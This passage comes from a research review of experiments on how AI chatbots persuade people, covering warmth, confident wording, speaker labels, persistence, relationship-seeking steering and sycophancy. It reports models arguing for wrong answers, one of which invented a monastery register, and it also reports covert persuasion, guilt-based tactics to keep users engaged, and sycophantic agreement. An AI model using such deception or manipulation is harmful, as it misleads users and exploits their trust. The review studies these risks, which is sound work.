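Accuracy fell by about six points in both cases, so the warm rewriting did no additional harm on these tests. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to a distribution shift, a mismatch between the long, casual conversations in the training data and the single factual questions in the tests. On this view, the models lose some of their ability to answer such questions, whatever tone they are trained to use.

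The cold-training control did little harm, but the control that left the tone unchanged did a lot. Several differences could explain this. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations, and their models had around 8 billion parameters, while Ibrahim and colleagues ran the cold control only on much larger models. The unchanged replies came from ChatGPT as users had shared them, whereas GPT-4o had rewritten the cold ones and may have improved them. Cold training might also do some damage but offset it by teaching a model to be direct. A preprint of the first study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), already included the cold control for two models. Shi and colleagues cite the preprint but do not discuss this control in their main text.

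Some of their own results suggest that warm training can still make models less honest. They built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, in two versions. One was warm throughout, and the other matched the tone to the task, such as direct for mathematics, firm for correcting false beliefs and warm for emotional support. Warm training on this set changed accuracy on the three factual tests by no more than 3 points in any model, which supports the explanation based on mismatched data. But all three warm models did worse on an honesty test, which measures whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it otherwise states. They scored 9 to 23 points lower than before training, and 7 to 29 points lower than the models whose tone varied with the task. The test has only 125 questions, so the smallest of these differences could be due to chance.

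Instructing a model to be warm can also reduce its accuracy without any training, in which case forgetting can't be the cause. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the warm instruction from the earlier study, and its score on TriviaQA fell from 73% to 62%. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, which looks for an exact match and could penalize a chatty answer. A prompt that asked for warmth only in emotional conversations avoided the loss. Warm prompts had less consistent effects on a Llama model, which improved at mathematics and got worse at medical reasoning.

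Their experiments hardly test whether warmth increases sycophancy, because the three models already gave the sycophantic answer in at least 93% of cases on their measure before training, which left little room for an increase. The finding that warm models agree more with mistaken users therefore still stands, although comparing them with a model trained without a change in tone would strengthen it.

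None of these training experiments measured persuasion, and the side effects of warmth could increase or decrease it. A model that tends to agree with the user may abandon its argument as soon as the persuadee objects. Extra factual errors might barely reduce its persuasiveness, because false claims seem to persuade about as well as true ones. A trial comparing warm and neutral persuaders that write their own arguments should therefore count the claims in each condition, check their accuracy and record how often the persuader concedes a point. If these measures differ between conditions, any difference in persuasion can't be attributed to tone alone.

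## Confident wording and the speaker's identity

Confident wording is harder to isolate than warmth because it belongs to both tone and content. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) shows how easily the two get mixed up. Its method treats hedges as information by assigning each hedging expression a range of confidence levels that it conveys. But when a model then rewrites an answer using those hedges, it is instructed to "preserve the original meaning" and adjust only the tone.

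### One sentence in three versions

The speed-limit example gives a simple case:

- Hedged: "A 20 limit will probably reduce serious injuries."
- Plain: "A 20 limit will reduce serious injuries."
- Maximized: "A 20 limit will absolutely reduce serious injuries."

All three versions contain the same prediction, but the hedged one also indicates that the prediction may be wrong. Suppose a listener takes "probably" to mean a 70% chance and the plain sentence to mean 90%. If they trust the speaker, the hedged version should convince them less, which is a reasonable response to its content.

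Adding "absolutely" comes closer to changing only the tone, because the plain sentence already commits the speaker to the prediction. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that people hear plain statements as confident. But a maximizer such as "completely" can also change the claim, depending on its position in the sentence. "A 20 limit will completely prevent serious injuries" is a much stronger claim than that the limit will reduce them.

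An experimenter could partly separate tone from content by stating the probability as a number and varying only the emphasis. One chatbot would say "I'd put the chance at 90%" and another would say "The chance is 90%, no question about it". Both give the listener the same estimate, though the second sounds surer of it. The experiments below vary the wording without stating a number, so their comparisons of hedged and plain wording mix tone with content.

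### Maximizers in a quiz for money

Much of the interest in confident wording comes from a quiz experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, by Liu, Salvi, Schoenegger and colleagues. In the 2026 version, 888 people answered ten questions with two options each and earned money for correct answers. Of these, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with another participant and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders earned a bonus when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for.

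Some questions were ordinary trivia and some asked for forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks. Others paired the right answer with an invented one, like a civilization called "Shiamesh".

| Correct answers (%) | Alone | Human persuader | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader argued for the right answer | 70.2 | 78.0 | 82.4 |
| Persuader argued for the wrong answer | 70.2 | 62.4 | 55.1 |

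When Claude argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Claude's lead was 3.5 percentage points in truthful persuasion and 10.3 in deceptive persuasion.

To find out why, Liu and colleagues counted hedges, boosters and maximizers in the persuaders' messages and ran a mediation analysis. Claude used 0.15 more maximizers per 100 words than the human persuaders did. Each extra maximizer per 100 words was associated with 10.4 points more compliance, so the indirect effect through maximizers was about 1.5 points. Claude used fewer hedges and boosters than the humans did, but neither predicted compliance.

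When the analysis also included message length and emotional tone, maximizers accounted for only 1.4 points of a 7.9-point lead. Length accounted for an estimated 4.8 points, but with an interval from −1.4 to 10.9. Maximizers were the only statistically significant mediator because their contribution, though small, was estimated precisely.

The difference in wording was also tiny. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, or 700 per quiz, so a difference of 0.15 maximizers per 100 words is roughly one extra maximizer per quiz. It seems unlikely that one more "absolutely" across ten conversations made people noticeably more compliant. Maximizers may instead occur alongside some other feature of the messages that had this effect, a possibility that Liu and colleagues also raise.

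The word lists are crude, too. The maximizer list has eight entries, including "totally" and "ultimately", but "definitely", "certainly" and "clearly" appear on none of the three lists. In one conversation, Claude argued that Luther was the reformer's first name and invented a monastery register listing him as "Brother Luther". The software would find no maximizers in those messages, but it would count "that's right" and an opening "well" as boosters. The messages probably sounded authoritative because of the fabricated document, which is content.

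A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, gives a further reason for doubt. DeepSeek used more maximizers than Claude but was less persuasive, with 62.6% compliance against Claude's 67.2% on the question types common to both. Maximizers again had a positive indirect effect in the mediation analysis, but an unmeasured factor cancelled it out.

Confidence may also work against a speaker when people recognize an error. Claude started about 13 points ahead of human persuaders, and its lead shrank by about a point per question. Compliance with Claude fell significantly only when it argued for wrong answers, and compliance with human persuaders showed no such decline. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports a related but very small effect for chatbots that display a confidence level. After people learned whether the answers were correct, their trust dropped more if the display had shown high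 confidence (d = 0.11, about a tenth of a standard deviation).

### A lead without maximizers

Hackenburg and colleagues found that, in the contest with expert humans, AI used fewer maximizers, boosters and hedges than the humans did. Adjusting for all three did not reduce its lead. If maximizers do persuade, using fewer of them should have made the AI less persuasive.

The task may explain part of the disagreement. Someone answering a trivia question often has little other evidence, so a partner's certainty is a useful clue to who knows the answer. A policy question may have no correct answer, so a listener has more reason to ask for arguments. The persuaders also differed. The contest used newer models and told them to lead with facts, and sentences packed with facts leave less room for words like "absolutely". Its human persuaders included champion debaters, who may have learned to sound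 confident.

Neither study randomized the markers, so both marker analyses have the usual weaknesses of mediation analysis. The contest did randomize a limit on length and speed, which erased the AI's lead over coached debaters. This is experimental evidence for an explanation based on the volume of information, whereas the evidence for the explanation based on maximizers is only correlational. The two studies may not conflict, since length accounted for the largest estimated share of Claude's lead in the quiz.

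### Randomizing certainty

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, randomized how certain the AI sounded. They had 304 Americans each judge 24 statements, half factual claims and half opinions, on a scale from 0 to 100. After each judgment, people read an AI response and judged the statement again. A language model wrote each response in a neutral tone, then reworded it into a hedged version and a confident version. The AI was always right on factual claims.

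People moved 10.6 points towards the AI's position after hedged responses, 15.6 after neutral ones and 13.2 after confident ones. Hedging clearly reduced persuasion, but confident phrases such as "undoubtedly" were no more persuasive than a neutral tone and may have been less so. The published standard errors give an interval of roughly 0.1 to 4.7 points for the neutral tone's advantage over the confident one, so the advantage could be close to zero. Neutral wording also made people more likely to switch sides altogether than hedged wording did, while confident wording had no significant advantage over hedged wording on this measure.

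The experiment varied certainty and detail independently. Going from one fact and one source to at least two of each, with added statistics, increased the shift by about 4 points, slightly less than hedging reduced it. This comparison may overstate the effect of hedged wording, because some hedges also changed the claim. For example, "I cannot provide a definitive answer" partly withdraws the answer that follows. People misread the AI's position about equally often in all three tones, so confusion about its position does not explain why hedging reduced the shift.

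The comparison between neutral and confident wording is therefore the better test of tone, and in that comparison the extra confidence did not help. This fits the observation that plain statements already sound confident. A persuasive chatbot may get most of the benefit of sounding confident by leaving out hedges.

In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), confident wording affected whether people detected errors in an AI's reasoning, rather than whether they agreed with it. Each of 800 people read one AI explanation of a moral judgment about an image and a short text. Most explanations contained a planted flaw: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. The experimenters changed words to make the tone hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral or confident ("definitely", "without doubt"), then asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error.

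| Tone | Said there was an error (%) | Agreement (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4 | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0 | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5 | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. However, the error rates in the table seem to include the flawless explanations. People flagged 39 to 69% of the flawed ones, depending on the flaw, so 40.5% is too low a rate for those alone. Some of the drop may therefore have occurred because people were generally less willing to accuse a confident speaker of a mistake, not because they were less able to spot one.

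The lack of an effect on agreement is also less conclusive than it looks, because the difference between any two tones has an interval of about ±0.3 on the 7-point scale, or about ±5 points on a 100-point scale. Most of the differences that Wu and colleagues found would fit within that interval.

Hedges also affect whether people act on what an AI tells them. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), hedging only the replies that were wrong cut people's acceptance of them from 59% to 34%. When the system chose where to hedge, it sometimes hedged correct replies, and acceptance of those fell from 87% to 49%. The second drop is based on few cases and could be due to chance, but it suggests that people respond to the hedge whether or not it is warranted.

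Visual signals of doubt can work differently from hedges. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tests displays of a model's uncertainty. Marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more overall, without helping them detect its errors. People may see the marks as a sign of care or honesty, while the sentence itself stays as firm as before.

### The same words from an AI or a human

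Speaker identity is easier to isolate than confidence, because an experimenter can change the label without changing the message. Gallegos and colleagues did this with written policy messages and found that an AI label reduced their persuasiveness little or not at all.

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested the comparison in live conversations. Each of the 955 participants described a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that they held, and an AI argued against it using facts and evidence. The experimenters randomized whether they introduced the AI as an AI tool or as a human expert, and whether it wrote in a human-like conversational tone. The conversations reduced confidence in both kinds of belief, and the reductions did not differ significantly between conditions.

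If belief changes varied as much as in *Just the Facts*, and half the participants saw each label, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 3.7 points between the labels. That is about a third of the standard debunking effect in that paper, so the trial could have missed a label that changed the effect by a fifth. The trial still counts against the idea that debunking works mainly because people regard a machine as neutral or all-knowing. If that were the main reason, presenting the AI as a person should have removed most of the effect.

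Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, argue that chatbots reduce these beliefs "not because of but despite being perceived as AI", which implies that being seen as AI makes them less persuasive. A small effect of this kind would be compatible with both label experiments above.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people answering reasoning questions relied on real AI advisers 83% of the time and on real human advisers 65% of the time. But the AI and the humans wrote their own advice, so the gap combines the effect of the adviser's identity with the effect of the advice itself. In another of their experiments, merely hinting that the AI considered a certain answer correct persuaded people much less than a conversation with the AI did, so the AI's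 endorsement alone evidently does not account for its influence.

The confound can also hide a difference. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports similar changes of opinion whether people talked to a human or a bot, and suggests that the quality of the arguments matters more than their source. But the effects could also be equal because the bot argued better and lost some persuasiveness for being a bot, and only a label experiment can distinguish between these two explanations.

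The quiz experiment offers a rough check on whether beliefs about a partner's identity affected compliance, because people with human partners often guessed wrong. Of those who gave an answer, 157 thought their partner was human and 161 thought it was an AI, and the two groups did not differ significantly in compliance. With groups this small, believing in an AI partner could still have raised compliance by up to about 8 points. Among Claude's partners, 91% believed they were talking to an AI, compared with 51% of the humans' partners. Given that 40-point difference, even an 8-point effect would explain only about 3 points of Claude's 7.6-point lead.

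### What a label with no effect leaves open

A label can change persuasion only by changing what people believe, and chatbots often give themselves away. Roughly,

measured effect of the label = share of people whose belief it changes × effect of that belief.

If believing that the speaker is human adds 5 points, but only 40% of the people who would otherwise have assumed it was an AI believe the "human" label, the measured difference will be 2 points. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's AI label could change almost nobody's belief.

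An average effect of zero can also hide opposite reactions. Some people may trust a machine more because it seems impartial, while others trust it less because it has no life experience. The same person may have both reactions. To detect this, a label trial would have to measure these beliefs or compare people with different attitudes to AI.

Labels such as "AI tool" and "human expert" identify the type of speaker but not its purpose. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, disclosing the chatbot's persuasive instructions reduced persuasion. Similarly, in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people led to see a model as politically biased rated it as less persuasive (d = −0.31) and trusted AI chatbots slightly less in general (d = −0.10). Yet in *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds did not reliably weaken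 the debunking. People may accept an open attempt to persuade them but not bias or a hidden purpose.

The speaker is also a stranger under both labels, so a null result is only weak evidence about how far people would follow an AI they believe is on their side.

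## Persistence: longer conversations and repeated attempts

All three forms of persistence (more turns, renewed requests after a refusal, and further sessions) usually add content as well as pressure. In a longer conversation about the speed limit, the chatbot can make more claims and answer the person's objections. After a refusal, a persuader will often offer a new reason or ask for less, perhaps a one-month trial of the limit. Further sessions also bring new arguments, and between sessions the person can think, read the news or talk to neighbours.

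### Repeating the pressure without new arguments

To measure pressure alone, an experiment would have to hold the arguments constant and vary only the asking. Every participant could receive the same six arguments for the speed limit in the first reply. If a participant still said no, the software would randomly assign them to one of four groups, all with the same number of further turns.

| | No further request | Three further requests |
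|---|---|---|
| No new arguments | Neutral chat about the town | The same chat, plus "Would you support it now?" |
| New arguments | Six more arguments | Six more arguments, plus the same question |

The top row isolates pressure, and the left column isolates additional content. Randomizing at the moment of refusal matters because people who agree at once never face a second request. If 60% agreed immediately, a 5-point effect of pressure on the rest would average 2 points across all participants.

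The requests should not restate the arguments, since someone who missed a point the first time could learn from hearing it again. If participants ask questions, the chatbot could answer from the same fact sheet for every group. Participants must be free to leave, and the analysis must include those who do. Otherwise, the groups under pressure would lose their most annoyed members. The outcome should be a private rating, repeated a week later, because some people will say yes just to end the conversation.

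### More turns in one conversation

In the levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared conversations with a single 200-word message by the same model. Conversations were 2.94 points (41%) more persuasive with GPT-4o and 3.60 points (52%) more persuasive with GPT-4.5. These figures imply that the messages alone had an effect of about 7 points, roughly two-thirds of the conversations' effect.

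The comparison changes the amount of text and the time spent as well as the number of turns. Seven replies will normally contain far more than 200 words, and the average conversation lasted nine minutes, while 200 words take about a minute to read. At the study's slope of 0.30 points per claim, ten extra claims would account for the whole 2.94 points. Comparing people by how many turns they chose doesn't isolate the effect of extra turns either, because participants could stop after two, and those who stayed for ten may have been more open to persuasion from the start.

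*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear benefit from interaction. In two experiments with 3,681 Americans, GPT-4 argued against each person's view on immigration or on what schools should teach. It used a generic message, a message tailored to the person, a six-turn conversation in which it argued directly, or a six-turn "motivational interview" in which it asked questions and responded to people's own reasons for changing their minds. The researchers had predicted that both conversations would beat both messages, with the interview doing best. But the two messages and the direct conversation had similar effects, and the interview was often the weakest.

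| | Hackenburg and colleagues | Argyle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | UK adults | US adults who disagreed with the message |
| Models | GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 | GPT-4 |
| Conversation | 2 to 10 turns, average 7 | 6 turns |
| Effect of a single message | About 7 points | Roughly 2.5 to 4 points |
| Gain from conversation | 2.9 to 3.6 points | None detected |

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Argyle and colleagues estimated that they could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points. A gain of 41 to 52% on a 3-point effect is only 1.2 to 1.6 points, which they could easily have missed. Interaction may therefore have helped by the same proportion in both studies. The newer models may also have made better use of the extra turns, and people hearing arguments against their own view on a divisive issue may be harder to persuade.

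Argyle and colleagues did more than most to check that content stayed constant. They had GPT-4o summarize the main argument of each AI text in one sentence, then converted the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. When plotted, the summaries from all four conditions overlapped heavily, although the full texts formed separate clusters. But a one-sentence summary doesn't show whether a text contains three supporting facts or twelve. The summaries overlapped even for the interviews, in which the model supplied no new arguments, so the check cannot detect large differences in how much argument people received.

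Those interviews are useful evidence because they added turns without adding the model's arguments. On immigration, they did not significantly change attitudes. But they involved listening rather than pressure, so they can't show what insistence would do.

In the contest with expert humans, extra turns also seemed to matter mainly for what they contained. Conversations with the AI held to human speed averaged about as many turns as those with the unrestricted AI (6.4 and 6.5) but persuaded people less. They were only about as persuasive as conversations with coached debaters, which averaged 4.7 turns. In the second debunking experiment by Costello and colleagues, one tailored message had about four-fifths of the effect of a full conversation, so a good first message may leave little for later turns to add.

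Comparing across studies is less informative. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of seven studies in which three factors explained most of the variation: the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a one-off message. Seven studies are too few to separate these factors reliably, especially if the studies with newer models also tended to use conversations.

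### Pressing on after a refusal or a goodbye

*聊天机器人正悄然左右人类选择* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper 科技日报 (Science and Technology Daily), reports research finding that some chatbots use guilt and the fear of missing out to draw departing users back into the conversation. This is a plain example of persistence, but the result concerns only whether people stay. A user might stay for ten more minutes out of guilt without believing anything new.

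A related tactic is commitment escalation, which usually means getting someone to agree to a small step before asking for a larger one. Unlike pressure after a refusal, it builds on earlier agreement. Hackenburg and colleagues included it among the seven ways of encouraging donations that persuadees rated in the fundraising experiment. They drew on *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), which tests eight persuasion strategies. Persuadees rated the AI 12.6 points higher than professional canvassers for commitment escalation. But the AI's instructions gave it a single strategy, explaining what a donation would achieve, so the ratings are poor evidence that it escalated its requests, let alone that escalation raised money.

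The debunking chatbot that could not use evidence or reasoning comes closer to pressure without arguments. It tried to change people's minds for three rounds and produced only about a quarter of the usual effect. However, Costello and colleagues compared it with a chatbot that used evidence, not one that stopped after the first round. Its later messages also did more than repeat a request.

None of these results shows whether continuing to press someone after they refuse changes their beliefs. Pressure might wear people down or provoke them to defend their position. Lengthening a conversation can't distinguish these possibilities if the chatbot adds a new argument every time it asks again.

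### How quickly the effect fades

Repeated sessions matter more if the effect of a single session soon fades. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues re-surveyed 2,782 persuadees from the attitude experiments with expert humans, typically ten months after their conversations.

| Persuader | Immediate effect (pp) | Effect 5 to 10 months later (pp) | 95% interval for the later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
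| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

The AI's lead shrank from 5.6 to 1.5 points. The earlier fundraising appeals, whether from the AI or the canvassers, had no detectable effect when people made a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

Studies with shorter follow-ups found that more of the effect remained. In the levers study, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Lin and colleagues found that roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month after conversations about elections. In Walter's first experiment, people's views on support for Ukraine were still closer to the middle a month later. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, while attempts to strengthen those beliefs showed no effect.

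Together, the results suggest that most of the loss comes early. If an effect faded by the same proportion every month and 14% of it remained after ten months, about 82% should remain after one month. In the levers study, only half that much remained. The two studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough, but a fast drop followed by a slow one fits both results better than steady decay.

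A persuader who returns before the effect has gone could build on what remains. Let E be the effect of one session and r the share that survives until the next. If every session works as well as the first and its effect fades at the same rate, the total immediately after the nth session is

E × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) = E × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r).

If each monthly session added 10 points and 40% of the effect survived each month, the total would be 14 points after the second session and 15.6 after the third, and it would never exceed 16.7. Repetition would help mostly by keeping the effect from fading. This calculation could overestimate the total if the persuader runs out of good arguments, or underestimate it if what remains after the first month fades more slowly.

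### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A field experiment in November 2026 tested repeated exposure directly and found a small effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

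Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. The 21 points are a change in the share of people who gave a particular answer, so they should not be compared with effects on a 0 to 100 scale. The open conversation had about eleven times the effect in standard deviations, compared with 21 times in percentage points.

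The covert effect is small even after allowing for chance. With three equal groups and no adjustment for people's earlier opinions, its 95% interval would be about ±0.09 standard deviations. The upper end, about 0.12, is a third of the open conversation's effect.

Openness was only one of the differences between the groups, so the results don't establish that persuasion works better in the open. The open conversation was about the policy from start to finish, while the covert chatbot had to wait for the topic to arise, and some people may hardly ever have discussed economic policy with it. Those who did had probably come for something else, such as help with an essay, and may have paid little attention to a passing argument. A covert chatbot also can't press its case for long or ask the person to reconsider without being noticed.

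Timing could widen the gap further. The open conversation came at the end, whereas a covert argument from the second week had more than a month to fade. An invented case shows how much reach and fading could matter:

average effect = share of people reached × share of the effect remaining × initial effect.

If the covert chatbot reached a quarter of its users and moved each of them by 0.36 standard deviations, as an open conversation did, the initial average effect across all users would be 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.09. If 40% of that remained at the end, the average would be 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.036. This almost exactly matches the measured effect, even though the example assumes that each covert conversation was initially as persuasive as an open one.

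People in the open group may also have guessed what answer the researchers wanted, which would inflate that group's shift. Openness itself is a less convincing explanation. If concealment explained the weak effect in the field experiment's covert group, it should also have made Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot less persuasive, but that chatbot was about twice as persuasive with its goal hidden as with its goal disclosed.

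Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations. Tadepalli argues similarly, citing the lack of evidence that AI persuasion is working outside studies. The field experiment is good evidence that a chatbot that waits for users to bring up politics has little influence on the average user over two months. It is weaker evidence about how persuasive each contact was, and it did not test a chatbot that raised the subject itself every week.

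A further trial could give everyone the same amount of discussion about one policy, with the same arguments. It would randomize whether the discussion happened in one sitting or in eight weekly sessions, and whether the chatbot disclosed its purpose. Every group would answer the final questions the same number of days after its last session. With 3,160 people divided equally among the four groups, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.10 standard deviations from either spreading out the discussion or disclosing the chatbot's purpose.

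## Perceived devotion: AI that seeks a relationship or takes the user's side

People who talk to a chatbot every day may come to see it less as a persuader and more as a friend. They might then give its arguments more weight, or ask it for advice they would otherwise have sought from someone else. Short experiments with an unfamiliar chatbot can't detect either change.

### What researchers can measure

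Perceived devotion is a belief, so researchers measure it indirectly. Useful signs are that people feel understood by the AI, believe that it cares, feel sad when the conversations end and are willing to act on its advice. In their steering experiments, Kirk and colleagues asked people each week how much they agreed with seven statements, such as "I felt that the AI really understands me" and "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Their measure of reliance combined people's wish to discuss problems with the AI between sessions with their use of its information or advice.

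None of the seven statements is about whether the AI cares about the person or is on their side. Someone can also act on advice simply because it is good. High ratings therefore suggest perceived devotion but don't establish it.

A warm tone is a property of a message, but what the message means to the user may also depend on its context. "I'm here for you" may seem like a stock phrase in a first reply, but it could mean much more after a month of daily conversations, or if it seems to come from a person. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials with 492 people that used a text version of a procedure for making strangers feel close. In emotional exchanges, the AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when it was labeled as human.

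### Setting the dose of relationship-seeking

Kirk and colleagues trained their steering vector for relationship-seeking on 15,896 pairs of replies. One reply in each pair sought a relationship, for instance by expressing emotion or interest in the user, and the other avoided one. Let P₀ be the probability that the unsteered model gives to a reply, and P the probability once the vector has been added. Training uses the score

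S = log [P(seeking) / P₀(seeking)] − log [P(avoiding) / P₀(avoiding)].

If the vector doubles the probability of the seeking reply and halves that of the avoiding one, S = log 2 + log 2, or about 1.39. Training adjusts the vector so that adding it raises S and subtracting it lowers S, which lets one vector push the model toward either kind of reply.

The trials set the dose, the multiplier λ, to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, where 0 leaves the model as its developer released it. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 other models on the same behaviour, and the median model from 2025 matched a dose of about 0.28. The moderate dose of 0.5 is therefore not far from what people already use.

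### Four weeks of conversations

The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, who talked to a steered Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The software randomly assigned each person to one of the five doses, to emotional or political topics, and to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session, then answered follow-up questions after a month without the AI.

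The table compares the average of the two relationship-seeking doses with the average of the two relationship-avoiding ones, over the four-week trial.

| Rating (0 to 100) | Difference (pp) |
|---|---|
| AI seems more like a friend than a tool | +14.48 |
| Perceived understanding | +10.34 |
| Engagingness | +7.40 |
| Sadness at parting | +6.04 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 |
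| Reliance | +2.71 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
| Helpfulness | +0.22 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one for helpfulness, whose interval runs from −1.85 to 2.29 points. People therefore felt closer to the relationship-seeking AI without finding it noticeably more useful. Attachment peaked at the moderate dose and was lower at the strongest, perhaps because open displays of emotion from a machine make people uneasy.

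The appeal of relationship-seeking AI faded over the month. In the first session, people rated it 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding AI, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. Sadness at parting rose over the same month, by 1.92 points a week on average and slightly faster with relationship-seeking AI. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting the AI more while liking it less. But most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose access, so it may reflect the end of the study more than steadily growing attachment.

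The topic affected reliance more than the AI's manner did. People assigned to emotional topics scored 8.61 points higher on reliance than those assigned to political ones, about three times the effect of relationship-seeking. Part of this difference may come from how reliance was measured, since debates about UK policy, unlike conversations about a job or a marriage, usually don't produce advice to act on. Memory had little effect on attachment, although people clearly noticed it.

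As a behavioural test, the researchers told participants at the end that the servers would shut down and let them choose whether to spend extra time saying goodbye. Of the participants, 44% did so, but they were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to relationship-seeking AI than to relationship-avoiding AI. The strongest evidence for attachment therefore comes from participants' self-reports.

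These results concern attachment, and a person can miss an AI without believing what it says. Kirk and colleagues also collected data on influence but have reserved those analyses for a separate paper. People in the political group rated their support for a policy before and after the AI argued for it, and all participants discussed moral dilemmas and whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity.

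Even those analyses would not fully separate the relationship from the argument, because steering also changed how often the model agreed with users. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5, though the trials used a slightly narrower range of doses. Some of the users' attachment may therefore come from the model agreeing with them every day rather than from its jokes and expressions of feeling.

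### Agreement and flattery

Sycophancy combines agreement, which is mostly content, with flattery, which is mostly delivery. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) varied the two separately while 224 people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot. The chatbot either shifted towards the person's opinion or kept presenting both sides, and it was either complimentary or neutral.

Agreement made the chatbot seem more authentic and raised trust when its tone was neutral, but lowered both when it also complimented the user. Sun and Wang suggest that people accept one friendly signal as sincere but suspect a motive when they see two at once. In the flood-barrier trial, by contrast, which used different cues, warmth and tailoring worked better together than either did alone.

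Both interactions come from small groups. With 56 people per group, Sun and Wang had an 80% chance of detecting an interaction only if it was at least three-quarters of a standard deviation, so their estimate may well be too large. They also measured trust in the chatbot, not changes in opinion about self-driving cars.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that directly measured the opinions of 3,285 Americans on four political topics. After a short conversation with a chatbot that affirmed their view, people held it more extremely and with more certainty. A chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect.

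The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested which part of sycophancy was responsible for its effects. Some of the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots gave facts about the topic, while others only validated or disagreed (described by Hedrih, 2026, in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in how extreme and certain people's views were, and validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation.

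The same division between liking and persuasion appeared in the experiments on rapport. Validation can still do harm, because people consistently chose the sycophantic chatbots, which they judged unbiased, over the disagreeable ones. Validation may therefore bring people back to a source whose selection of facts then changes their views.

One-sided facts can mislead even someone who reasons well. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models an assistant that draws its examples from the world as the user imagines it instead of from the world as it is. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the 20-mile-per-hour limit works. They expect 80% of studies to be favourable if it works and 40% if it doesn't. Each favourable study then doubles the odds:

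odds after five favourable studies = 1 × (0.8 / 0.4)⁵ = 32, or a probability of 97%.

The calculation is correct if the studies are a fair sample. If the chatbot mentions only favourable studies, the person would have heard five of them whether or not the limit works, so they should still be at 50%. In an experiment where people tried to find the rule behind number sequences, those who used an ordinary GPT model became 5.4 points more confident between the first and third rounds, and this can happen without any false statement.

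Sycophancy can also change what people intend to do. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. In one experiment, also described in the 2025 preprint, people talked with an AI for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives. Those whose AI took their side became more convinced that they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship.

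All these effects push people further in a direction they already favoured. To change someone's mind, a chatbot would have to stop agreeing at some point, and none of these trials shows how much of that person's goodwill it would keep.

### Whom people turn to for advice

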